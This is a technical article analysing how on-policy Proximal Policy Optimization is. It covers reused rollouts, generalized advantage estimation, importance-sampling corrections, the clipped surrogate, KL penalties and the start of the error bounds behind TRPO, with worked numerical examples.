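# How on-policy is PPO? Clipped updates, reused rollouts and learning from interventions

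## What on-policy learning means and how PPO reuses its data

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It has become one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods, with applications in video games, robot control and language model training.

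In each cycle, PPO runs its current policy (the rule that picks actions) and records what happens. It then updates the policy many times on that recording, discards the recording and starts again. Most descriptions call PPO an on-policy method, meaning that it learns about a policy from that policy's own behaviour. But the first update changes the policy, so every later update in the cycle uses data from an earlier version. Whether PPO still counts as on-policy depends on how far the policy has moved by then and on how one defines the term.

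### States, actions, rewards and advantages

In the standard picture, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out for engineering students, an agent interacts with an environment. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds), chooses an action aₜ (a set of motor torques) and receives a reward rₜ, a single number. The environment then moves to the state sₜ₊₁. A rollout is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards.

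The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives each action a probability in each state. In PPO it is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters θ. Three further quantities measure how well a policy does:

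- The value V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy chooses every action from there on.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and leaves the rest to the policy.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Nobody hands the agent these numbers, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V.

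All three depend on the policy and change when it does. For example, in a state where going left leads to a return of 10 and going right to a return of 4, a policy that picks each half the time has a value of 7, and the advantages are +3 for left and −3 for right. If the policy shifts to choosing left 90% of the time, the value rises to 9.4 and the advantages become +0.6 and −5.4, even though the environment hasn't changed.

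### On-policy and off-policy learning

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. An on-policy method evaluates or improves that same policy. An off-policy method learns about a different policy, called the target policy, so it can use data from more sources. Gammelli and colleagues mention recordings of human demonstrators and of conventional, non-learning controllers. They also warn that off-policy methods tend to be more complicated, less stable and slower to converge.

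The usual examples are Sarsa and Q-learning. Both keep a table of action values and correct one entry after every step. In each step, the agent starts in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The step size α sets how much the entry changes.

| | Sarsa (on-policy) | Q-learning (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Data for one update | s, a, r, s′ and the next action a′ | s, a, r, s′ |
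| Update | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)) |

The rules differ in one term. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the value of the action a′ that the agent chooses next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, whether or not the agent takes it.

That one term can change what the agent learns to do. In a standard teaching example an agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step costs 1 point; stepping off the cliff costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent explores by picking a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the cliff edge, because its values assume that every later action will be the best one. The agent still slips at random, so now and then it goes over.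 Sarsa's values include the slips, and it learns a longer path away from the edge, which earns more reward for as long as the exploration lasts. (If the exploration fades out gradually, both methods end up on the short path.)

Given s and a, the reward and next state depend only on the environment, so a transition collected with an old policy is still a valid sample for Q-learning. Sarsa's update also uses the next action, which the old policy chose, so old data pulls its estimate toward the old policy's value.

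### Why the policy gradient calls for fresh data

PPO descends from policy-gradient methods, which skip the table and adjust the policy's parameters directly. The quantity to increase is the expected return: a sum over all possible rollouts of each rollout's probability times its return. The difficulty is that a rollout's probability depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent doesn't know. The way round it, which Gammelli and colleagues derive step by step, uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. It turns the gradient back into an average over rollouts, and the logarithm splits each rollout's probability into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they drop out. With advantages in place of raw returns, which makes the estimate less noisy, the result is

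ĝ = average over t of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

where Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage. A step along ĝ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

The average is over rollouts from the current policy. After a single update the policy has changed slightly, but the batch still comes from the previous policy. Its actions and states are in the wrong proportions for the new policy, because a policy that acts differently also reaches different states. Its advantages also compare actions with the old policy's average return.

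The two-action example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of going left, controls the policy, and p is the probability of left. The true gradient is 6p(1 − p), where 6 is the gap between the two returns. It is 1.5 at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the policy settles on left. But if we keep applying ĝ to the original batch, in which each action appears half the time with advantages of +3 and −3, the gradient comes out as 1.5 at every value of p. That is almost three times too large at p = 0.9 and about 25 times too large at p = 0.99, and because the estimate never shrinks, the updates keep pushing the policy toward left. Schulman and colleagues reported the same problem at full scale. They wrote that taking repeated steps on this objective with the same data is "not well-justified" and often led to destructively large changes in the policy.

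In supervised learning, the training data stay valid as the model changes. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after the classifier is updated, so making many passes over a reshuffled dataset is a good way to learn faster. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the policy being trained. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) starts from this contrast and treats PPO as an attempt to reuse data in reinforcement learning as supervised learning does.

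The motive is cost. Taking one step per batch and then collecting again is sound but wasteful, particularly on a physical robot.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The advantages Âₜ have to come from somewhere, and PPO normally gets them from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Its building block is the critic's one-step error:

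δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δₜ is the reward the agent got, plus the critic's estimate for the state it landed in, minus the critic's estimate for the state it left. A positive δₜ means the step went better than the critic predicted. If the critic's estimates were exactly right for the policy, δₜ would equal the advantage of aₜ on average. They never are, so δₜ alone is a biased estimate of that advantage.

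Adding the next error reduces the dependence on the critic. In the sum δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ the middle estimate cancels, which leaves rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ): two real rewards, and a critic's estimate that enters later and with a smaller weight. Each further error swaps in another real reward. GAE takes a weighted average over all these lengths, and the algebra collapses into a discounted sum of one-step errors:

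Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between noise and bias. At λ = 0 only δₜ remains, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1 the sum equals the discounted rewards that followed, minus V(sₜ). The critic's mistakes then no longer bias the gradient, but every estimate includes the randomness of the rest of the rollout. The 2017 PPO experiments used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so the weight on later δ terms halves about every 11 steps and is under 5% after 50.

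PPO collects rollouts of fixed length, so in practice the sum stops at the end of the recording and the critic's value for the last state stands in for everything after it. (This has a side effect. Döring and colleagues point out that near the end of an episode the truncation piles the leftover weight onto the longest available estimate. Correcting the weights gave them a sizeable improvement on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.)

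Every term after δₜ depends on what the agent did later in the same rollout. A sensible action followed by blunders gets a low advantage estimate, and GAE does not estimate what the best continuation would have earned. In this respect PPO resembles Sarsa rather than Q-learning.

### PPO's loop and its 320 steps

The 2017 paper outlines one iteration of PPO, and *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) gives fuller pseudocode. The iteration goes as follows.

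1. Run the current policy for T steps in each of N parallel copies of the environment. For every step, store the state, the action, the reward, the critic's estimate and the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action.
2. Compute an advantage for every stored step with GAE. Add the critic's estimate back to each one to get the target on which the critic will train.
3. Pool the N × T transitions, shuffle them and cut the pool into minibatches. The order no longer matters, since each transition carries its own advantage.
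4. For each minibatch, compare the probability that the policy now gives each action with the stored one, and take one gradient step on an objective that uses this ratio and clips it to limit the change. The same step usually trains the critic as well.
5. When the minibatches run out, an epoch is over. Reshuffle and repeat until K epochs are done.
6. Discard the data and return to the first step with the new policy.

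*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that uses PPO throughout, describes the sampling as without replacement, so each transition turns up exactly once per epoch. The pseudocode of ObjectRL, a software library, likewise has the advantages computed before the first epoch begins and reshuffles the data at the start of each one. During the updates the policy changes at every step while the stored probabilities and the underlying advantages stay as they were. (Many implementations rescale the advantages within each minibatch, but that does not update them to the new policy.)

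The number of steps this adds up to depends heavily on the settings. For the simulated robots on which Schulman and colleagues first compared their objectives, they collected 2,048 transitions per iteration, with minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs. That makes 32 steps per epoch and 320 per iteration, assuming a single copy of the environment (they list no number for this task). Their other experiments come out quite differently:

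| Task | Transitions per iteration | Minibatch size | Epochs | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo simulated robots | 2,048 | 64 | 10 | 320 |
| Atari games | 1,024 | 256 | 3 | 12 |
| Roboschool humanoid, running forward | 16,384 | 4,096 | 15 | 60 |
| Roboschool humanoid, chasing a target | 65,536 | 4,096 | 15 | 240 |

In every row, only the first step is strictly on-policy, because the policy is still the one that collected the data. A random minibatch of those transitions therefore gives a fair estimate of the policy's gradient. In the MuJoCo setting, the other 319 steps are off-policy. A full training run there lasts a million transitions, or about 156,000 gradient steps, of which fewer than 500 are on-policy. The number of steps doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, though, since 319 tiny steps may leave it closer to its starting point than 11 large ones.

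### Between A2C and the replay buffer

Huang and colleagues showed that PPO reduces to an older algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), when it runs for one epoch with the whole batch as a single minibatch. People had treated the two as separate methods for years. A2C collects a batch, takes one policy-gradient step on all of it and collects again. Its objective contains the logarithm of the action's probability, where PPO's has a clipped ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. With only one step per batch, the new and old policies are identical when PPO takes the step, so the ratio is 1 for every action and clipping has no effect. The gradient of the ratio is the ratio times ∇log π, which equals ∇log π when the ratio is 1, as in A2C.

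They checked this in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, on CartPole, a small task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They gave PPO the same optimizer, learning rate and rollout length as A2C, switched off its remaining extras and trained both with the same random seed for 3,000 steps. The summed weights of each layer agreed to all four decimals printed. One small task would be thin evidence for a claim about performance, but here it only had to confirm that the code obeys the algebra. (Their remark that the ratio stays at 1 throughout the first epoch needs the single-minibatch condition. With 32 minibatches the policy has already moved when the second one comes up.)

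Like Döring and colleagues, we can therefore view a PPO iteration as one A2C step followed by further steps whose direction becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

Replay-buffer methods reuse data much more than PPO does. They store a large number of past transitions and sample from them at random, so one minibatch can mix the behaviour of many old policies, some of them thousands of updates out of date. Modern versions of Q-learning often work this way, and so does ACER, an actor-critic method that was compared with PPO in the 2017 experiments. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 and PPO in 19. A2C, which doesn't reuse data, led in one game on each measure. The algorithms differ in more than reuse, and each score averages only three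 trials, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of reuse itself, but they do show that PPO, with its limited reuse, could compete with a method that uses a full replay buffer.

### Why textbooks call PPO on-policy

OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* lists PPO as an on-policy algorithm without qualification, and the Rényi Institute's lecture notes *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* count it among the most popular on-policy methods. This is a reasonable description of the design. PPO collects every batch with its latest policy and never carries data over into the next iteration. Its advantages estimate how well the behaviour policy does, without taking a maximum over actions as Q-learning does. PPO also can't be expected to work on an archive of human demonstrations, because it relies on data from a policy close to the one it is changing.

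The label "on-policy" is wrong for 319 out of 320 individual gradient steps. "Nearly on-policy" would be more accurate, but it is vague about how near.

That question is about staleness, meaning how much the policy's action probabilities, the states it would visit and the true advantages differ from those in the data by the last step of an iteration. Interventions raise a separate question, which is whether the learner's value estimates should include the interventions' effects. If a technician cuts the motors whenever a robot in training gets close to a staircase, the rewards recorded after that point depend on the technician as well as on the policy. A learner may count them as consequences of walking toward the stairs, much as Sarsa counts its own slips near the cliff, or it may disregard them and estimate what the robot could have earned if left alone. The age of the data doesn't determine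 which of these a learner does. Q-learning can update on a transition the moment it happens and still leave the slips out of its values, while a method that averages the returns in a year-old log includes the effects of everything that happened, including the technician's interventions.

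## The clipped objective, what it corrects and what it leaves out

Importance sampling gives an exact correction for learning about one policy from another policy's data. PPO applies only part of this correction because the rest is too noisy to be useful. It relies on its clipped objective to keep the new policy close enough to the old one that the error from omitting the rest stays small.

### The performance-difference identity

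Suppose an iteration started with the policy π_old, and a number of gradient steps have turned it into π_new. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that expresses the gain in expected return, J, through the old policy's advantages:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = average over π_new's rollouts of Σ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)

Each action the new policy takes has a score, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that state. The gain is the discounted sum of these scores.

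The proof uses a cancellation like the one in GAE. If we add up the discounted one-step errors, γᵗ(rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)), along a rollout of the new policy, using the old policy's exact values, every value except the first cancels. This leaves the rollout's return minus V_old(s₀). Over many rollouts, the returns average to J(π_new), and the starting values average to J(π_old) because both policies start from the same states. Each one-step error averages to A_old(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of an advantage.

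The left-or-right example from the previous section provides a check. The old policy chose each direction half the time, and the advantages were +3 for left and −3 for right. A policy that goes left 90% of the time should gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, and its value does rise from 7 to 9.4.

This is exact, and it uses the advantages that PPO estimates from its rollouts. But the average is over rollouts from the new policy, and PPO has only rollouts from the old one.

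### Reweighting the old rollouts

Importance sampling is the standard way to turn an average over one distribution into an average over another. It multiplies each sample by its probability under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For a single action, this weight is the probability ratio

wₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

In the left-or-right example, when the policy goes left 90% of the time, the left samples get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the right samples a weight of 0.2. The weights change the gradient from 1.5 to 0.54, the correct value. The batch still uses the old advantages, +3 and −3 instead of +0.6 and −5.4. Both are too high by 2.4, but adding the same constant to every advantage in a state doesn't change the average gradient.

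So with a single decision, one ratio per sample corrects everything. A rollout contains many decisions, and the chance of reaching step t depends on all the earlier ones. The probability of a rollout up to step t is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so its factors cancel in the weight and only the policy ratios remain:

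gain = average over π_old's rollouts of Σ γᵗ (w₀ · w₁ · … · wₜ) A_old(sₜ, aₜ)

The last factor, wₜ, corrects for how often the new policy would take this action in this state. The factors before it correct for how often the new policy would reach the state. Ratios from after step t don't belong in the weight. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that these ratios average to 1 and contribute only noise.

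Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, works out when the product of earlier ratios equals the change in the state's probability on every rollout. It does if only one history leads to each state, as in text generation, where the state is the text so far. If several histories can lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches the same position by different paths, the product is still right on average, but rollouts that reach that state can carry different weights, which adds noise. In either case, calculating the product takes almost no extra computation, since PPO already stores the old probabilities and computes the new ones.

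The obstacle is variance. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculated it for an idealized case in which the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The variance of the product is then

e^(tσ²) − 1

If σ = 0.1, a typical ratio is about 10% away from 1, and the variance of the weights is 0.01 after one step, 1.7 after 100 steps and about 22,000 after 1,000. At 1,000 steps, more than half of the weights are below 0.01, and a few very large ones keep the average at 1. An estimate from a realistic number of rollouts would depend almost entirely on whether it included one of those large weights.

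### What PPO leaves out

PPO keeps wₜ and drops all the earlier ratios. What remains is the surrogate objective, so called because it stands in for the true return:

average over the batch of wₜ Âₜ

Dropping the earlier ratios amounts to assuming that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, equally often. PPO took this over from its predecessor TRPO. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made the substitution openly, because the way the visited states depend on the policy makes the exact expression hard to optimize. (PPO also drops the factor γᵗ, as most implementations of policy-gradient methods do.)

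The advantages stay frozen as well, so they describe how good an action is if the old policy makes all the later decisions. This looks harmless at first, since the exact formula for the gain contains old advantages too. But compare the exact gradient, which Döring and colleagues write in the form

∇J = average over π_old's rollouts of Σ γᵗ (w₀ · … · wₜ) ∇log π_new(aₜ | sₜ) A_new(sₜ, aₜ)

This formula contains the new policy's advantages. The two formulas agree because differentiating the gain also differentiates the earlier ratios. If step 50 turns out well, the derivatives of those ratios raise the probability of the actions at steps 0 to 49 that led there. Siboni calls this credit routing. PPO has no counterpart to it because it drops the earlier ratios, so its gradient would need the new policy's advantages instead of the old ones.

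PPO can't easily estimate the new policy's advantages because, as Döring and colleagues point out, running GAE on the old policy's rollouts estimates the old policy's advantages. Estimating the new policy's would take either fresh rollouts, which reuse is supposed to avoid, or another set of ratios for the later steps, which brings the variance back. Döring and colleagues also give a practical reason for the simplification. A product of ratios ties each transition to everything before it in its rollout, whereas a transition with one ratio and a fixed advantage can go into a shuffled pool. Minibatches from such a pool are less noisy because they don't consist of long runs of similar, neighbouring states.

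Both errors occur in a small example. An agent walks through a left or a right door and then presses a red or a blue button. The reward is 1 for pressing red behind the left door or blue behind the right door, and 0 otherwise. The old policy chooses both the door and the button uniformly at random, so every state has a value of 0.5. Both doors therefore have an advantage of 0, while the button has an advantage of +0.5 if it is the rewarded one for that door and −0.5 if it is not.

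Now suppose that a few updates have raised both the probability of red behind the left door and the probability of choosing the left door to 0.6. The expected return is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, a gain of 0.06. PPO's surrogate puts the gain at 0.05, because only half of the recorded button presses took place behind the left door. If the probability of the left door had instead fallen to 0.4, the true gain would be 0.04 and the surrogate would still be 0.05. Multiplying the surrogate gain by the ratio for the left door, 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, gives the true gain in both. The frozen advantages cause a separate problem. The left door is now the better choice, with an expected return of 0.6 against 0.5, but both doors still have an advantage of 0 in the batch, so nothing pushes the policy toward the left door until the next iteration.

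Siboni measured these errors on sequences of six choices among four symbols, short enough to enumerate and so compute the exact gradient. The policies were far apart, with a KL divergence of about 0.33. On a task that rewarded only the last symbol, the cosine between PPO's average gradient and the true one was 0.20 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). More data wouldn't have helped, because this is the direction of the average. The full product had no bias, but the mean squared error of its estimate of the gain was about ten times PPO's (2.90 against 0.30). A compromise, which raises the product of earlier ratios to the power 0.25 to shrink it toward 1, did better than PPO on both measures, with a cosine of 0.53 and an error of 0.20.

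Training gave similar results. On a longer version of the two-door task, with a table of probabilities as the policy, PPO needed 70 iterations, the full correction needed 85 and a mild correction (power 0.1) needed 50. Dropping the product, as PPO does, therefore looks better than keeping all of it and somewhat worse than keeping a little. These test problems are tiny, though, and the drift in the gradient test was much larger than in an ordinary PPO run.

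The omission should hurt most in long rollouts, and language models now produce rollouts of thousands of tokens. Cai and colleagues studied GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models that has no critic but keeps the single-action ratio. The ratios of individual tokens stayed fairly stable along the text, while the ratio for the whole preceding text drifted further from 1 toward the end. They replaced each token's ratio with the geometric mean of all ratios up to that token, tightened the clipping for later tokens, and reported average scores up to 48% higher than GRPO's in mathematics and 12% higher in coding. These gains don't isolate the effect of the missing correction, because the geometric mean is not the exact weight and the clipping changed at the same time.

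### The clipped surrogate

The surrogate itself doesn't limit how far the policy moves. It grows in proportion to each action's probability, so many steps on the same batch would push the policy toward whichever actions happened to look best in that batch, far outside the region where the omitted corrections are small. TRPO maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. This requires second-order optimization, which is complicated and doesn't work with dropout or with a network shared by the policy and critic.

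Schulman and colleagues wanted something that ordinary gradient ascent could handle. Their clipped surrogate is

L = average over the batch of min( wₜ Âₜ , clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. A common setting is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The objective then uses the smaller of two products, the ratio times the advantage and the clipped ratio times the advantage.

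When the ratio is inside the range, both products are equal and the sample contributes its usual gradient. Outside the range, the result depends on the sign of the advantage. Take an advantage of +2 or −2 and a ratio of 1.5 or 0.5:

- The action was good and is now more likely (Â = +2, w = 1.5). The products are 3 and 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, a constant, so the gradient is zero.
- The action was bad and is now less likely (Â = −2, w = 0.5). The products are −1 and −1.6. The minimum is again the constant, and the gradient is zero.
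- The action was bad but is now more likely (Â = −2, w = 1.5). The products are −3 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped one, so the gradient continues to push the probability down.
- The action was good but is now less likely (Â = +2, w = 0.5). The products are 1 and 1.6. The minimum is unclipped, and the gradient continues to push the probability up.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, lay out the same cases for a general ε. With ε = 0.2 they come to this:

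| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability |

A sample therefore stops contributing to the gradient only after the policy has moved far enough in the direction that the sample favours. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the sample can still correct it, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped products. With the clipped product alone, the gradient would vanish on both sides of the range, and if a good action's probability had fallen below the range, its own samples could not raise it. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

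Because the clipped objective takes a minimum, it is never larger than the unclipped surrogate. It can still overestimate the policy's performance, because the surrogate can itself be too high. Schulman and colleagues therefore claim more than their argument establishes when they describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic estimate, or lower bound, of performance. In the two-door example with a drift to the right, every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping changes nothing, and the clipped objective gives a gain of 0.05 when the true gain is 0.04.

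Clipping has no effect at the first gradient step of an iteration. As in the comparison with A2C, every ratio is still 1, so PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. Clipping begins to act only when earlier steps have moved some ratio out of the range. The omissions don't matter at the first step either, since the earlier ratios are also 1 and the advantages are current. Schulman, Levine and colleagues make the more general point that the surrogate matches the true return to first order around the old policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the return. This result doesn't determine how small the step must be, and the next section covers the error bounds that researchers have proved.

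### An example with two routes

An agent chooses between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10, but half the time an interruption reduces it to 0, so its average reward is 5. Route B always gives 8. The old policy picks B with probability 0.3 and A with probability 0.7. The value of the state is therefore 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, so B has an advantage of +2.1 and A has an advantage of −0.9. The clip range is 0.2.

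Samples of both actions push the policy toward B at first. B's samples raise B's probability until its ratio reaches 1.2, at 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The policy keeps moving past that point because A's samples still contribute a gradient. They lower A's probability until its ratio falls to 0.8, at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The two probabilities add up to 1, so B's probability is then 0.44.

| Probability of B | B's ratio | A's ratio | Samples still pushing toward B |
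|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A and B |
| 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.91 | A only |
| 0.44 | 1.47 | 0.80 | None |

B's ratio ends at 1.47, well past the clipping threshold of 1.2, even though the clip followed its formula for every sample. It removed each sample's incentive beyond a certain point but did not limit B's probability.

Two features of PPO combine to produce this. First, when a policy converts a list of scores into probabilities, as language models do, each sample changes the score of every action in its state. The gradient derived in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that a sample that lowers the score of its own action raises the others. Second, as *BandPO* (2026) points out, a fixed range of ratios permits a change in probability proportional to the old probability, so likely actions can change more. Here the permitted change is 0.14 for A and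 0.06 for B. An action with an old probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before its own samples dropped out.

The example used exact advantages, so each trip along A counted as −0.9. In a real batch, the estimates would often depend on whether the particular trip was completed or interrupted. Completed trips would then get 10 − 5.9 = +4.1 and interrupted ones 0 − 5.9 = −5.9. If the batch contains equal numbers of both, the end point is still 0.44. Above a ratio of 0.8, A's samples still average −0.9 and lower its probability. Below 0.8, clipping removes the gradient from the interrupted trips, and the completed trips, which have positive advantages, raise A's probability again.

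In this case clipping only slows the agent down. There is a single decision, so the ratio fully corrects for the old data, and the agent would do best to choose B every time. After the iteration, the policy's expected reward is 6.32 out of a possible 8. The next iteration collects new data, resets all the ratios to 1 and can raise the probability of B from 0.44 to about 0.55. Clipping helps only when the surrogate is unreliable, and PPO doesn't check whether it is.

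### Why clipping sets no bound

With one state and small steps, the policy settles at a predictable point. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on thousands of states, because its parameters affect every state at once, so a step that improves the policy in one state also changes it in others. A sample outside the clipping range contributes no gradient, but its ratio can still change as the rest of the batch updates the network.

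Wang and colleagues proved this. Suppose a sample no longer contributes to the gradient because its ratio is too high or too low. If the gradient of the whole batch points even partly in the direction that moves this ratio further out, a small enough step along that gradient will do so. This can easily happen because similar states tend to produce similar gradients. Optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, make it more likely because they continue for a while in the direction of earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) found that the ratios grow as the number of epochs rises.

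Overshooting causes a similar problem. In the two-route example with exact advantages, one large step might take B from 0.35 to 0.6. Both ratios would then be past the point where clipping zeroes their gradients, so the policy would stay at 0.6 for the rest of the iteration. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this lack of a corrective gradient as the basic flaw of clipping and says it forces PPO to rely on extra devices such as early stopping or an adaptive learning rate. Wang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a "rollback" that slopes the objective downward outside the range to push the ratio back.

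Even when the ratio stays inside the clipping range, the new policy may be far from the old one, because PPO checks only the action that the agent took. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first action. The other two probabilities could move to 0.4999 and 0.0001 while the recorded ratio stays at exactly 1. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, or with the bell-shaped distributions common in robot control, the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio remains in the range. A large batch makes such extremes less likely, since samples from similar states would include the other actions. Clipping still doesn't guarantee that the policies stay close, so *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) has to assume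 a limit on the KL divergence at every gradient step.

### The KL penalty and the 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues also tried restraining the policy with a penalty. This version of PPO maximizes

average over the batch of wₜ Âₜ − β KL(π_old, π_new)

where KL(π_old, π_new) is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each recorded state. It takes all actions into account, including those that the agent didn't choose, and it pulls the policy back more strongly the further it strays.

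The difficulty is choosing β. In the two-route example, the surrogate and the penalty balance when B's probability is 0.79 for β = 1, 0.55 for β = 3 and 0.37 for β = 10. These numbers also depend on the size of the rewards. If every payment were ten times larger, the same β would let the policy move much further, whereas clipping would still stop at 0.44, because it depends only on the signs of the advantages and on the ratios. (Rescaling the advantages, as many implementations do, removes much of this difference.)

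The adaptive version therefore adjusts β after each iteration by comparing the average KL divergence with a target. It halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. Because β changes only after an iteration ends, a single iteration can still overshoot. Schulman and colleagues saw this happen occasionally, and β soon adapted.

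Colletti and Holzinger argue that clipping is a kind of KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until clipping removes the sample from the update, and then takes the value that cancels the sample's gradient. On five simulated robot tasks, the two formulations produced indistinguishable training curves. The identity is correct, but it holds almost by construction, and the coefficient is negative for good actions, which is unusual for a penalty. It still shows how clipping differs from an ordinary KL penalty, which pulls on the policy as soon as it moves, while clipping only removes the gradients of individual samples.

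The 2017 paper compared these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. Each run's score was its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Objective | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio only, no clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
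| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The clearest result is that the ratio alone isn't enough. With up to 320 gradient steps per batch, the unrestrained objective averaged worse than a random policy. One task pulled the average below random: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, on which the objective did far worse than random. The older objective without the ratio did about as badly or worse, according to the paper, which doesn't give those scores. So correcting the proportions of the actions solved the one-decision example completely, but did little for these robots until something also restrained the policy.

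The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped setting beat the best penalty by 0.08, but clipping at 0.3 scored below several penalties. Each score averages 21 runs over very different tasks, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across runs. Colletti and Holzinger cite later work by Hsu and colleagues in which a KL penalty matched or beat clipping on other kinds of tasks.

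Schulman and colleagues nevertheless settled on clipping at 0.2. In a further comparison, that version outperformed TRPO, A2C and several other methods on almost all of the same seven tasks. It also maximized its objective while staying close to the old policy, at least in the one case they plotted. After the first iteration on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the KL divergence from the old policy was about 0.02. By comparison, the move from 0.3 to 0.44 in the two-route example has a divergence of about 0.04.

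## Mathematical results on the error that reuse adds

Several theorems bound how fast the error from PPO's omitted corrections can grow as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They show that the error is small for small enough updates, but their constants are so large that they don't guarantee this for the updates people use in practice.

### The guarantee behind TRPO

Kakade and Langford proved the first such limit in 2002, for a new policy that usually acts like the old one and switches to an improved one with some small probability. In the 2015 paper that introduced TRPO, Schulman and colleagues extended it to any two policies:

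J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ surrogate gain − C · KL_max, where C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The surrogate gain is the improvement expected if the new policy visited the same states as the old one.

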